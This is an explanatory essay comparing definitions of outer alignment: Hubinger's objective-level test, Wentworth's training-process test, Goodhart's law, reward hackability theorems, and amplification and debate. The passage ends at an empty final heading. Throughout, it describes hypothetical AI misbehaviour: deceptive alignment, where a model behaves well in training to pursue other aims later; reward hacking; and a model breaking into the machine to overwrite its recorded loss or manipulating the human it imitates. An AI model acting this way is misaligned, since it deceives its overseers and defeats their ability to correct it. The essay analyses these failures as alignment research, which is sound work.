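# Definitions of outer alignment: judging the objective or judging the whole training process

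## What outer alignment means and why its definition is disputed

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that act as people intend, and outer alignment is the part that concerns what developers train a system to do. Most current systems are built with machine learning, in which developers choose a score and an algorithm searches for a program that earns a good one. Researchers roughly agree that outer alignment is about whether a system that did very well by that score would be one that people want. They disagree on the exact definition, and several incompatible ones have circulated since 2020. As a result, one researcher may call a failure an outer alignment failure while another denies that outer alignment had anything to do with it.

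### How training produces a model

To train a large neural network, developers choose an *objective*, the loss or reward function used to score the model. For an agent that moves through mazes, the reward might be 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An optimizer, usually a form of gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters slightly in the direction that improves the score on some examples. These examples come from the *training distribution*, the range of inputs that training covers and how often each appears. The maze agent's training distribution might contain only small mazes with red doors. *Deployment* is the model's use on its real task, such as moving through actual buildings. If those buildings have blue doors, there is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs in training and those in deployment. The objective, the data, the network's architecture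 and the optimization procedure together make up the training process.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, used the red doors to show how much a score can leave open. During training, "reach a door" and "reach something red" assign the same score to everything the agent does. Put the agent among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, and the two come apart. It may head for the doors, or it may navigate with great skill to the red objects. (It may also simply get lost.)

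*Inductive bias* determines whether training produces the door-seeker or the red-seeker. The term means whatever makes a training process prefer one model over another that fits the training data equally well. For instance, a process that favours simple programs may produce the red-seeker if a colour is easier to detect than a door. Evan Hubinger, one of the paper's authors, relied on this point in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. In his version of the maze, a green arrow is at the exit throughout training, but is somewhere in the middle of the larger mazes that follow. He argued that an arrow-seeker and an exit-seeker behave the same way in training, so the difference in how they generalize has to come from the inductive biases.

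Hubinger argued that training on deployment inputs, or continuing to train as new ones arrive, would still leave a risk of catastrophe, because each new input is a small deployment in which the model acts before it can be corrected. He also put little trust in the standard statistical guarantees about generalization. Many of them assume that training and deployment inputs are independent draws from one distribution, but in practice something always changes between the two, even if it is only the date.

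In *deceptive alignment*, a harder case, a model behaves well in training because it expects this to serve other aims that it will pursue later. An agent that aims to reach green arrows, for example, might head for the exit until its developers stop correcting it. Hubinger and colleagues illustrated this with a toy example on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but the agent's own aim is to reach corner B as often as possible over five episodes, of which only the first two are training. If it goes to B in a training episode, the optimizer changes its aim, and it reaches B only once in total. If it goes to A in both training episodes and to B in the remaining three, it reaches B three times. Good behaviour in training is therefore the better strategy for a misaligned agent, under three conditions that Hubinger and colleagues set out. The agent's aim must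 extend across parameter updates, the agent must have some model of the objective that training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. In 2019 all of this was hypothetical. Hubinger and colleagues reported no experiments and called their work speculative.

### The 2019 definitions

The same paper introduced the contrast between inner and outer alignment to study one case, in which a trained model is itself an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A network that had learned to choose chess moves by running a tree search would qualify, but a bottle cap does not, because it keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything. They call a trained model that is an optimizer a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek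 word that they take as the opposite of "meta", because it sits one level below the optimizer that trained it.

The base objective is the one that training uses to score the model. The mesa-objective is the one that the model's own search uses, and no programmer writes it down. On these definitions, outer alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and the programmers' intended goal, or in the paper's words "aligning the specified loss function with the intended goal". Inner alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective. The first problem is called "outer" because its gap is between the machine learning system and the people outside it, and the second is called "inner" because its gap is within the system.

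A pair of equations in the paper shows why the second gap can open even when there is no first one. If the model computes the best policy by its own lights, then

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \, E[O_{base}(\pi_\theta)], \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \, E[O_{mesa}(\pi \mid \theta)].$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and π for a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Training picks the parameters whose policy scores best on the base objective. The mesa-objective appears only in the second equation, where it produces the policy, and training never scores it directly. Training can therefore select any mesa-objective that yields a high-scoring policy on the training data.

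The paper's main illustration is evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes but produced creatures who care about food, company and sex, and who sometimes decide not to have children. The paper offers this as an evocative analogy and warns that it will not survive close scrutiny. The analogy still shows how a process that selects by one criterion can produce something with aims of its own.

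### Models that are not optimizers

These definitions are quite exact within their setting, but they leave some failures unclassified when applied outside it. Suppose a maze agent rewarded for reaching doors performs no search and only follows a learned reflex to turn towards anything red. In a building with blue doors, it fails in much the same way as an agent that plans its route to red objects. Yet it has no mesa-objective to compare with the base objective, so the failure is not one of inner alignment. It is not an outer alignment failure either, since the programmers did want the agent to reach doors. The paper used an older and broader term for such cases, *robustness*, meaning continued good performance on the objective outside the training environment. But "inner" and "outer" sound as though together they should cover the whole problem, and many people used them that way.

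Commenters debated this confusion under John Wentworth's 2020 post *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*. Hubinger wrote that the 2019 definitions were precise but applied only to models that are optimizers, and that people, himself included, had started using the terms more broadly. He added that, in hindsight, the paper should probably have kept "inner alignment" for a general notion and coined a term like "mesa-alignment" for the specific one. Another commenter thought the general notion was a mistake because it would include every failure of robustness, and even plain incompetence, and so would no longer be about alignment.

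The dispute over the meaning of "inner alignment" also affected outer alignment, because the two terms had become a pair in which each covers the problems the other leaves out. If inner alignment covers every case in which a sound objective yields a model that generalizes badly, outer alignment concerns only whether the objective is sound. But if inner alignment covers only optimizers that get through training because it was imperfect, bad generalization must be classified elsewhere, and Wentworth's post placed it under outer alignment.

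Usage has not settled since. *Week 3*, a page from an alignment course at MIT, defines inner alignment broadly as a match between the goals a model pursues and the objective it was trained on. It treats mesa-optimization as one topic within inner alignment, alongside goal misgeneralization and deceptive alignment. A commenter on the forum post *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* offered a looser shorthand, in which outer alignment means getting an AI to know what people want and inner alignment means getting it to care. A reply pointed out that any sufficiently powerful AI will know what people want. By that shorthand, any such AI would be outer aligned. This is plainly not what the term meant in the 2019 paper, because a model's knowledge of what people want does not fix a badly chosen loss function.

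### Can an objective be aligned by itself?

The dispute is about more than wording, because it is unclear in what sense a reward can itself be aligned or misaligned. Safety depends on the model that training produces, and that model depends on the data, the architecture and the optimizer as well as the objective. The same reward for reaching doors can produce an agent that finds doors or one that collects red things.

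A simple test of an objective is to hold the rest of the training process fixed and call the objective aligned if training produces good models. This may be all a developer needs to know about a particular system, but the verdict applies to the whole training setup, and a change of data or architecture can overturn it. Objectives tend to stay in use longer than the data and architectures they are paired with. Within a few years, for example, researchers who trained image classifiers replaced plain convolutional networks with newer architectures but kept training image classifiers. A verdict on the objective that still held after such changes would be useful.

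The other natural proposal concerns only the objective, which must match what people really want. Let *U* be a function that measures how good an outcome is by the true goal, and let *r* be the objective. The two need not be equal, because the units and zero point don't matter. The proposal therefore requires only that *r* = *aU* + *b* for some constants *a* and *b*, with *a* positive. The expected value of *r* is then *a* times the expected value of *U*, plus *b*, so the two functions rank every policy in the same order.

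Even requiring equality up to scale and a constant is far too strict. Suppose the true goal values three outcomes at 10, 5 and 0, and an objective scores them at 10, 1 and 0. The top and bottom values force *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so the middle outcome should score 5, not 1, and the objective fails the test. But a model that can bring about any of these outcomes will choose the best one under either function. The two functions lead to different choices only when gambles are involved. For example, the choice might be between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 70 per cent chance of the worst. The gamble is worth 3 under both functions, but the certain outcome is worth 5 under the true goal and 1 under the objective. The requirement rules out every such disagreement, including those over gambles that no deployed model will ever face.

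The test is also impractical, because applying it would require someone to write down everything people care about, for every situation, and nobody can do that. It also rejects objectives that aren't meant to express human goals. For example, a loss that measures how closely a model's answers match those of a careful human expert is not a rescaled version of *U*, but a model that imitated the expert perfectly might be as safe as the expert.

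Even this strict test would not guarantee a safe model. If the programmers' entire goal were for the agent to reach doors, the reward for reaching doors would match it perfectly, but training on red doors could still produce the agent that runs after red objects. A useful definition has to set a weaker requirement for the objective and also cover the models that the objective selects.

The two main definitions both judge outer alignment by the models that perform best. Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, calls an objective outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, are aligned. Wentworth holds that outer alignment requires every system that performs well in the training environment to perform well in deployment too. Hubinger's definition therefore applies to the objective alone, while Wentworth's applies to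 the objective together with the environment and the rest of the training process. Hubinger also assumes a model that is optimal on every input it will ever meet, including those in deployment, whereas Wentworth takes the training data as they are, including their gaps.

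## The objective-level definition

Hubinger published an earlier version of his definition in January 2020, under the name "outer aligned at optimum". A loss function has this property if every model that performs optimally on it is at least trying to do what people want. To put this formally, let $\mathcal{M}$ be a class of models, each treated as a function from inputs to outputs, and let *L* be a loss function that gives each model a number, with lower numbers better. The lowest loss that any model in the class reaches is

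$$\ell^* = \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}} L(M).$$

Then *L* is outer aligned at optimum if

$$\text{for all } M \in \mathcal{M}, \quad L(M) = \ell^* \;\Rightarrow\; M \text{ is trying to do what we want.}$$

This condition describes models that no practical training run will produce, and Hubinger needed a separate argument for why they matter.

The word "trying" puzzled one commenter, who thought a literally optimal model would do what people want, without even harmless failures. Hubinger kept the word because the objective he most wanted to defend rewards imitating people. A model that imitates a person perfectly also makes that person's honest mistakes, and he still wanted to call such a model aligned.

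Hubinger's November 2020 version made two substantive changes. It added the phrase "perfect training and infinite data", by which he meant that the model has optimal loss on every input it ever encounters. It also replaced "trying to do what we want" with "intent aligned", which he defined in the same post. A model is intent aligned if the best policy for pursuing the goal inferred from its behaviour would do nothing that people would judge bad or dangerous. A medical model that plainly aims to cure patients but sometimes misreads a label would be intent aligned, because the best policy for curing patients never misreads one. The definitions of intent alignment and outer alignment briefly relied on each other, until a reader noticed the circularity and Hubinger rewrote the definition of intent alignment. Another commenter objected that nobody has said what a perfect inference from behaviour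 to goals would be.

Hubinger also dropped the words "at optimum" from the name. The November version therefore reads like a complete assessment of an objective, although it still doesn't cover models that fall slightly short of the best score.

### Why every optimal model must be aligned

The word "all" matters when several models tie for the best score. Suppose a delivery robot's score depends only on whether the parcel arrives by noon. One robot drives carefully and arrives at 11:50. Another runs over a dog and arrives at the same time. Both get the best possible score, so the objective is not outer aligned. The objective would pass a weaker definition that required only *some* optimal model to be aligned, because the careful robot is aligned.

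If a best score exists, Hubinger's version holds when some aligned model outscores every misaligned one, and the weaker version holds when some aligned model scores at least as well as every misaligned one. The weaker version is too easy to satisfy. A loss function that gives every model a zero makes every model optimal, including any aligned ones, so it passes the weaker test even though it carries no information about what people want.

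Anyone who relies on the weaker version also has to argue that training will pick the careful robot over the reckless one. This is an argument about inductive bias, and it can fail when the architecture changes. Hubinger's version doesn't require this argument, because it doesn't matter which of the tied models training returns. But under his version, an objective fails if even one of the tied models is bad, even if no training run would ever find that model.

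The formula counts an objective as outer aligned when there is no best score. Suppose a model earns one point per paperclip and the number of paperclips has no limit. For any model, another scores higher, so none is optimal, and "every optimal model is aligned" is true only because there are no optimal models. Hubinger obviously didn't intend this, and he listed a model trained to maximize paperclips as a failure of outer alignment. That is correct under the formula if the physical world limits the number of paperclips.

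Strictly speaking, whether a loss function is outer aligned also depends on the class of models considered, as Hubinger agreed in the comment thread *Is “outer alignment” meant to be applicable in the general case?*. He had used the class of all functions because it made the definition fully general, though he called that class obviously too large.

### Models that score well and models that want to score well

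The formula does not require an optimal model to have its score as a goal. But in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) graded proposals for outer alignment by asking whether people would like "a model that was trying to optimize for the given loss/reward/etc." He referred readers to the January definition for details, as though the two questions had the same answer, but their answers can differ.

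The loss that compares a model's answers with a careful expert's passes the January test if the expert is safe to imitate. But a model whose goal is a low recorded loss might, given the chance, break into the computer that stores the score, which the expert would never do. It could also influence the person it imitates. Hubinger mentioned a model that learns to imitate a human who consults it, and that gives simpler and less useful answers to make the human easier to predict.

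The answers to the two questions can also differ in the opposite direction. Suppose a model solves sums and has an internet connection, and the loss depends only on the sums. One of the optimal models gets every sum right and uses the connection to send out malware, so the objective fails the January test. But a model whose only goal was to get its sums right, and which could already do so, would have no reason to use the connection, and people might be quite content with it.

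Alex Turner, in *four usages of loss in ai*, added that "wanting low loss" is ambiguous. It could mean wanting a low number at the place in memory where the loss is stored, or wanting to predict the future perfectly, and these lead to very different behaviour. The question in the *Overview* therefore has no definite answer until someone specifies which meaning they intend.

Turner also objected more broadly to calling a loss function "aligned", which he considered a bad habit of thought at best. A loss is a signal that changes how a model thinks during training, and it need not express any goal. He preferred Hubinger's later framework of training stories, in which developers say how they want the model to think and act (the training goal) and why they expect a given training setup to produce such a model (the training rationale). In these terms, the question in the *Overview* concerns one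 training goal, a model that optimizes the loss, and developers are free to choose another.

A commenter under Turner's post defended asking whether badly behaved models get a high loss. Given enough time, gradient descent corrects behaviour that earns a high loss. If all bad behaviour earns a high loss, the remaining worries are that the optimizer gets stuck or that a catastrophe comes before the correction. This is a good reason to care about the January test, which concerns what models do, but it doesn't support asking about models whose objective is a low loss.

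The forum post *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* raises a difficulty for both. An agent whose only ultimate goal is a high score has a reason to search for grading errors that would raise its score. The January test is just as sensitive to such errors. If a grader of novels gives a masterpiece 1.0 and a meaningless string 1.1, then the optimal model prints the string, whether or not it has any goals. The post argues that the loss doesn't have to directly reflect what people want, since training may produce a good model without ever coming across the string. That seems right, so an objective can fail Hubinger's definition and still be useful in practice.

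### Does alignment at the optimum limit Goodhart's law?

No model reaches the optimum on a hard task, so Hubinger had to explain why alignment at the optimum matters. He appealed to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimizes hard for it. An objective that gives good results with today's models may give bad ones when more capable models optimize it harder. Hubinger argued that this is much less likely if the best possible models are known to be aligned. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had published a classification of Goodhart's law into four types in 2018. Hubinger claimed that alignment at the optimum almost entirely rules out two of them, the extremal and the causal, and keeps the other two, the regressional and the adversarial, from appearing in the limit.

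*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If the score is the true value plus an error, then choosing the highest scorer also selects for a large error. When both parts are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$, the expected true value of a model with score *s* is

$$E[V \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_E^2}\, s.$$

With equal variances, a model that scores 10 has a true value of 5 on average. If an objective is aligned at the optimum, no bad model gets the highest score, but as Hubinger said, the errors remain among lower-scoring models. He expected them to appear as models that pursue some stand-in for the objective, like the maze agent that goes for red things. This type of error is also fairly mild, since in the formula a higher score still means a higher true value on average.

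*Extremal* Goodhart is more dangerous. Here the score and the true value go together over the ordinary range and come apart at extreme scores. Hubinger's reason for thinking it nearly ruled out was that the relationship is known to hold at the extreme. But the definition guarantees only the end point. Consider three policies:

| Policy | Score on the objective | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.0 |
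| B | 0.99 | −10 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.9 |

A is the only optimal policy and is also the best one, so the objective passes. A training run that stops at 0.99 may nevertheless return B, which is a disaster. Developers who had C and kept training would have gone from a true value of 0.9 to one of −10 while the score went up. If further training leads to either A or B, it is worth doing only when the chance of reaching A is above 99 per cent. (With probability *p* of reaching A, the expected value is 11*p* − 10, and this exceeds 0.9 only if *p* is greater than about 0.991.)

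In the same table, whether the objective passes depends on the class of models. If C is the only model available, the objective passes. If B is added, B becomes the optimum and the objective fails. If A is added as well, the objective passes again.

Something like Hubinger's conclusion does follow if the models form a closed and bounded set and both the score and the true value vary continuously over it. Models with scores close enough to the best then cannot have a true value much worse than that of the worst optimal model. The definition does not specify how close the score must be. In the table, a run has to finish less than 0.01 below the top score. Nobody knows the corresponding number for a large neural network.

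*Causal* Goodhart arises when the score and the true value share a cause, so that raising the score directly does not change the true value. For example, careful work makes an answer both correct and pleasing to a reviewer, while flattery only makes it pleasing. If every top-scoring model gives correct answers, flattery alone cannot win the highest score, but it may still be the easiest way to get from a mediocre score to a good one. A model that has not reached the top score may have learned little else. Hubinger's claim that this type is almost entirely ruled out therefore has the same gap as his claim about extremal Goodhart.

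In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent knows the measure and games it. A deceptively aligned model is this kind of agent. If "optimal" covers every input the model ever receives, a model that behaves well in training and badly in deployment is not optimal, because it scores worse in deployment. Hubinger acknowledged that the guarantee does not apply to models that fall short of the optimum. This limit matters because a deceptive model can have a perfect score on everything its developers have checked so far.

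Part of the argument is still useful. If B scored 1.00 and A scored 0.99, better optimization would lead more reliably to B, so no improvement in training would help. An objective that passes Hubinger's test avoids this problem, but it offers no protection at the scores that real systems reach.

### Unhackable proxies

A stricter test would require a higher score never to come with a lower true value, at any point on the way up. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this precise for reinforcement learning. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected total rewards of a policy π under two reward functions, one of them the true reward and the other a proxy for it. The pair is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

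$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Otherwise it is unhackable. In the table, the objective ranks B above C but the true value ranks C above B, so the objective is hackable even though it is aligned at the optimum.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives 1 point for each, the pair is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and the bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen (2 points against 1), although the kitchen is truly worth more (3 against 2.5). In both cases, cleaning all three rooms is the best policy under both the proxy and the true reward, so Hubinger's test gives the same result.

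An unhackable proxy can also fail Hubinger's test. A reward that is the same for every policy is trivially unhackable, because it never ranks a worse policy above a better one. But it makes every policy optimal, including terrible ones. Unhackability therefore restricts ordering more than Hubinger's test does but allows more ties, and neither property implies the other.

Skalse and colleagues' main theorem shows that a proxy can rarely be unhackable. They assume finitely many states and actions, and a set of policies that contains an open set, which means roughly that some policy can be varied slightly in every direction without leaving the set. If a pair of reward functions is unhackable on that set, and neither function ranks all the policies equally, then both must rank the policies identically. The set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, meets this condition.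 On that set, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies as the true reward does and those that rank them all equally.

The proof rests on the fact that expected reward is linear. It can be written

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ counts how often the policy is expected to take action *a* in state *s*, with later visits counting for less. Each reward function thus picks out a direction in the space of visit counts. If two rewards point in different directions, some small change in the visit counts raises one total and lowers the other. Wherever policies have room to vary in every direction, that change is available, and it yields a pair of policies on which the rewards disagree. To be unhackable, the two rewards must therefore point the same way. One total is then a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, and this is in effect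 the matching test *r* = *aU* + *b* that Hubinger had rejected as too demanding.

Skalse and colleagues proved that the result still holds when we ignore bad policies, which a competent training process won't return. It holds for the set of policies within any margin ε > 0 of the best score, and also for policies that are nearly deterministic. A useful unhackable proxy always exists only when the set of policies is finite. For any true reward and any finite set containing two policies with different visit counts, there is a proxy that ignores some distinctions, keeps others and never reverses one.

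The theorem doesn't show that proxies usually lead to disaster, and Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict. The definition counts a proxy as hackable if some policy has a low score and a high true value, even when training would never find that policy. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. The experiments they cite, from 2022 and earlier, are more worrying. In some, the proxy and the true reward rose together for a while, then the true reward suddenly collapsed as the proxy kept rising. Pan and colleagues, for instance, built proxies by hand for several environments, and optimizing the proxy led to reward hacking in five of their nine settings.

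Later work has looked for something more lenient. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a definition that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024, which considers only proxies that are correlated with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if its optimal policy has a lower true reward than the reference policy:

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

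This is a graded form of Hubinger's idea that replaces "aligned" with "at least as good as what we have now", and it misses the same kind of case. If C is the reference policy, the optimum A is better than C, so the inequality does not hold and B goes undetected.

A test could detect B by requiring every model within ε of the best score to be aligned, without requiring the objective to rank those models correctly. Such a test is consistent with the theorem. The objective in the table fails it when ε is 0.01 but passes when ε is 0.005. The right ε depends on how close training gets to the optimum, which nobody can determine from the objective alone.

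### Amplification and debate

Hubinger wanted the definition partly to compare three proposals for training AI on questions that people cannot easily answer alone. *Amplification* starts with a human who answers a question with the help of a model *M*. Amp(*M*) denotes the human and the model together. For example, a person deciding whether a town needs a new bridge might ask the model about traffic, costs and the state of the old bridge, then combine the answers.

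In *imitative amplification*, developers train *M* to give the same answers as Amp(*M*). As *M* improves, so does Amp(*M*), and developers train *M* to match the improved version. If this process settles, the resulting model equals its own amplification. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who proposed the idea, calls this limit HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". It is equivalent to an enormous tree of people, each of whom can question other people before answering. Hubinger noted that a model reaches this limit only if it predicts perfectly on all possible inputs.

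Whether imitative amplification is outer aligned therefore depends on whether HCH is aligned. Hubinger thought it probably is, because everyone in the tree is human and developers can instruct them, for instance, not to run arbitrary computer programs. Commenters were less sure. One pointed out that human society is also made up of humans, yet it often does things no single intelligent person would have decided on. Another described how a misleading argument or a form of blackmail could corrupt one person in the tree and then spread to the others.

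The instructions can also make HCH less capable. A commenter observed that HCH is trivially safe if everyone in it refuses to answer anything except simple arithmetic, so calling it aligned means little unless one also says how capable it is. Hubinger agreed and said his real claim was that HCH with careful instructions is more likely to be too weak than misaligned.

*Approval-based amplification* keeps the human and the model together but changes the score. Developers now train *M* to give the answers that Amp(*M*) approves of most. Hubinger showed that at the optimum, the newest model maximizes the approval of a human who consults an older model, which in turn maximizes the approval of a human who consults a still older one, and so on down the tree. This is different from giving the answer HCH would like best. If persuasive nonsense can win approval, some of these models will produce it,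 and the humans who consult them will rely on it.

In principle, the human could write an answer first and then base approval on how close the model's answer is to it. The limit is then HCH again. Hubinger doubted this would work in practice, because the human still reads the model's answer before rating it and may be swayed by it.

In *debate*, two copies of a model argue before a human judge, and developers train the model to win. The first debater chooses which position to defend. As Hubinger explained, at the optimum it chooses the position most likely to win, so debate is outer aligned if honest and helpful positions win most often. They might not, because a false claim can have fewer points to attack than a true one or be easier to get across. An honest strategy must also do better than the best dishonest one, not just match it, because the definition applies to all optimal models.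 Letting each debater cross-examine earlier versions of the other may help, but nobody has shown that it makes honest positions win.

Hubinger concluded that imitative amplification has the strongest claim to be outer aligned, because it is the only one of the three schemes whose optimum people can describe. This reflects what researchers know and doesn't show that debate or approval would go wrong. The advantage may also be smaller than it looks. One commenter argued that, without further restrictions, people inside HCH could themselves search for the text that wins the most approval, which would recreate the problem with approval. Developers could also restrict the other two schemes, for instance by limiting debaters to direct quotations from a human-written text. The definition still gives researchers a specific question to ask about each scheme, and for imitative amplification that question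 is about people.

### Harm through side effects

The most sweeping objection to the January definition is that no loss function satisfies it. A commenter argued that for any optimal model *M*, we can imagine a second model *M*′ that is identical except that, when it starts up, it hacks the operating system or carries out "mind crimes", meaning computations that mistreat minds simulated inside the program. *M*′ gives the same output as *M* on every input, so it has the same loss and is also optimal. Since *M*′ is plainly not aligned, the loss function fails the definition. The commenter allowed exceptions for a loss with no optimal model and possibly for a loss that depends on something besides the output, such as a penalty on the model's complexity.

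In *Is “outer alignment” meant to be applicable in the general case?*, Hubinger replied that he would count every channel through which a model affects the world as part of its output. On this view, hacking the operating system is an output, so *M* and *M*′ are different functions and a loss function can score them differently.

This answers the claim that *no* loss function could pass, but the loss functions people use still fail. A loss that compares a model's text with a human's text ignores what happens in the operating system, so *M* and *M*′ still tie. Because the definition covers "all" optimal models, a single tie with a harmful model is enough to fail the objective. For an ordinary imitation loss to pass, someone would have to add a penalty for harm through every other channel or restrict the class of models to those that act only through text.

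Simulated minds are harder to deal with because their suffering need not affect any channel. Two programs may compute the same function while only one of them contains suffering, and if a model is just a function, the definition cannot distinguish between them. The condition that a model be "trying" to do what people want has a similar problem, because trying is internal to a program, and very different programs can compute the same function. A penalty on complexity would favour *M* over *M*′, since *M*′ does everything that *M* does and more. But a preference for simple programs is the sort of inductive bias that the definition was supposed to leave out.

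Hubinger was also asked about a model that exploits a security hole to change its own recorded loss. He called this an outer alignment failure because he considers the ways a loss function can be hacked to be part of its specification. Turner distinguishes between the loss as a mathematical formula and the loss as a computation running on a physical machine, and Hubinger's answer commits him to the second. This makes his definition much harder to satisfy. If the lowest possible loss is zero, a perfect imitator of a human expert is optimal, but so is a model that breaks into the machine and writes a zero into memory. Even the imitation objective that Hubinger wanted to defend is therefore not outer aligned unless the machine is secure against every model in the class.

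## The process-level definition

Wentworth's *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* defines outer alignment for systems that developers train and then deploy. Every system that performs well in training must also perform well in deployment, and a single exception counts as an outer alignment failure. If all the doors in training are red, the maze agent that runs after red things is such an exception, because it gets a top score in training and fails among blue doors. The training setup is therefore not outer aligned, even if the programmers only wanted the agent to reach doors. Under Hubinger's definition, the same reward is outer aligned, because an agent that is optimal on every input it meets finds the blue doors too.

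### The argument from perfect optimization

Wentworth stated his argument for reinforcement learning. If $r_t$ is the reward at step *t*, the optimal policy is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; E_{\text{train}}\Big[\sum_t r_t \,\Big|\, \pi\Big].$$

The subscript means that the average is over the training distribution, so situations that never occur in training don't affect which policy is optimal. If several policies tie, π* stands for any of them.

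Suppose training produces a policy with a malicious inner optimizer, and the policy behaves badly in deployment. If no other policy earns more reward in training, this policy is optimal but unaligned, which is an outer alignment failure by definition. If another policy does earn more, the training optimizer should have found it but didn't.

As a deduction, the argument has two premises:

1. Every policy that earns the maximum expected reward in training is aligned in deployment.
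2. Training returns a policy that earns the maximum.

It follows, almost trivially, that the trained policy is aligned. If the policy turns out to be unaligned, at least one premise is false, so anyone who accepts outer alignment (premise 1) must attribute the failure to imperfect optimization. Wentworth drew this conclusion about all inner alignment failures. Neither premise involves an inner optimizer, so the same reasoning applies to an agent that only follows reflexes.

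The verbal definition and the formula don't quite match. The verbal definition requires every system that performs *well* in training to be good in deployment, but the formula covers only systems that perform *best*. No training run on a hard task reaches the maximum, so under the formula premise 2 is false for practically every real model, and a failure can always be attributed to imperfect optimization. Reading "well" as "within some margin of the best" makes premise 2 achievable but premise 1 harder to satisfy. Wentworth did not say how wide the margin should be.

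His corollary leaves a narrow role for inner alignment, which a commenter on *Formal inner alignment prospectus* described as the "manipulation of imperfect search". Even if the objective, the data and the prior (the preference for some models over others before any data arrive) are all good, something that arises during training may still exploit a weakness in the search.

Wentworth took his main example from genetics. A parent has two copies of each gene, and a child normally has an equal chance of inheriting either one. Certain variants, which he called greedy genes, raise their own chance of being inherited. Suppose carriers of such a variant have 20 per cent fewer children than average but pass it to 90 per cent of them. In a stable population, where people have two children on average, each copy of the variant leaves 2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.44 copies in the next generation while the variant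 is rare, compared with one for an ordinary gene. The variant therefore spreads even though it makes its carriers less fit.

On this view, inner alignment is conceptually easy because developers only need to optimize the objective fully. Wentworth thought it could still be hard in practice, because perfect optimization is intractable if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. He concluded that the central task is to build optimizers without exploitable weaknesses.

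A greedy gene doesn't search, so it isn't an optimizer by the 2019 definitions, yet it gets past evolution's selection. The forum post *Confucianism in AI Alignment* makes the same point about training. A malicious optimizer might work out that some behaviour exploits a weakness in how training selects parameters, but other parameters could produce that behaviour by accident, and training would be just as vulnerable to them. The post's remedy is a training goal and process that nothing in the parameter space can abuse. One commenter compared this to solving the problem of writing correct software by saying "make correct software". The post's author agreed with the objection but kept the more modest claim that a system which accepts a badly behaved inner optimizer will also accept non-optimizers that behave the same way.

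The modest claim is right about what training accepts, but it doesn't settle what training is likely to find. A model that can reason about its training may discover exploits that random variation would rarely produce. This would be a reason to study inner optimizers separately, even if any model could exploit the same weakness.

### Birth control and masturbation

Wentworth introduced his definition with an analogy in which evolution is the optimizer, reproductive fitness is the objective and the environment of early humans is the training environment. He began with organisms that don't optimize anything. A virus that spreads quickly among the rodents of one Pacific island may spread badly on the mainland. The virus contains no inner optimizer that could cause this, and the problem is that fitness on the island is a poor guide to fitness elsewhere.

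Wentworth also called birth control an outer alignment failure. It did not exist in the ancestral environment, so wanting it did not lower anyone's fitness there, and even perfect optimization for that environment could have produced people who would want it. Masturbation, by contrast, was possible in that environment, and he called it an inner alignment failure. He supposed that it wasted a little reproductive effort, too little for evolution to eliminate it quickly, and that a human who was optimal for the ancestral environment probably wouldn't do it.

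The example makes the definition clear, but it is weak support for the argument because its claim about masturbation is a guess about biology. One commenter, who admitted to having no medical education, suggested that masturbation may not reduce fitness when sex is unavailable, and may even help by clearing out old sperm cells. If so, an optimal human might do it too, and it would not be a failure of optimization. Even if it does reduce fitness slightly, evolution just hasn't removed it yet, and it doesn't manipulate evolution the way a greedy gene does.

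The argument also has a logical problem, because it classifies whole policies but Wentworth applied it to one habit at a time. If people who masturbate were not optimal even in the ancestral environment, then evolution produced a suboptimal policy, and everything those people do, including taking birth control, is a result of imperfect optimization. To get his result, we have to consider whether a fully optimized human could have had the habit. This repair seems fair, and his definition allows it, because one optimal human who would use birth control is enough to make the setup fail.

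A further weakness is that evolution has no moment of deployment. Natural selection still acts on people today, including those who have fewer children because they use birth control. If the last hundred years count as training, then birth control was available during training and falls into the same category as masturbation. AI systems that are fixed after training don't have this problem, because their developers know when they stopped updating the model.

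For such systems, the distinction can matter in practice. Two teams could end up with the same red-chasing maze agent, with identical parameters. Team X used only red doors and trained until the score stopped rising. Team Y included some blue doors but stopped early, when the agent was succeeding in 95 per cent of mazes. Both agents will fail in the same way in a building with blue doors. By Wentworth's definition, however, Team X has an outer alignment failure and should change its data, while Team Y may only need to train for longer. The diagnosis depends on how the agent was trained, which nobody could determine from its behaviour.

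### What counts as the training process

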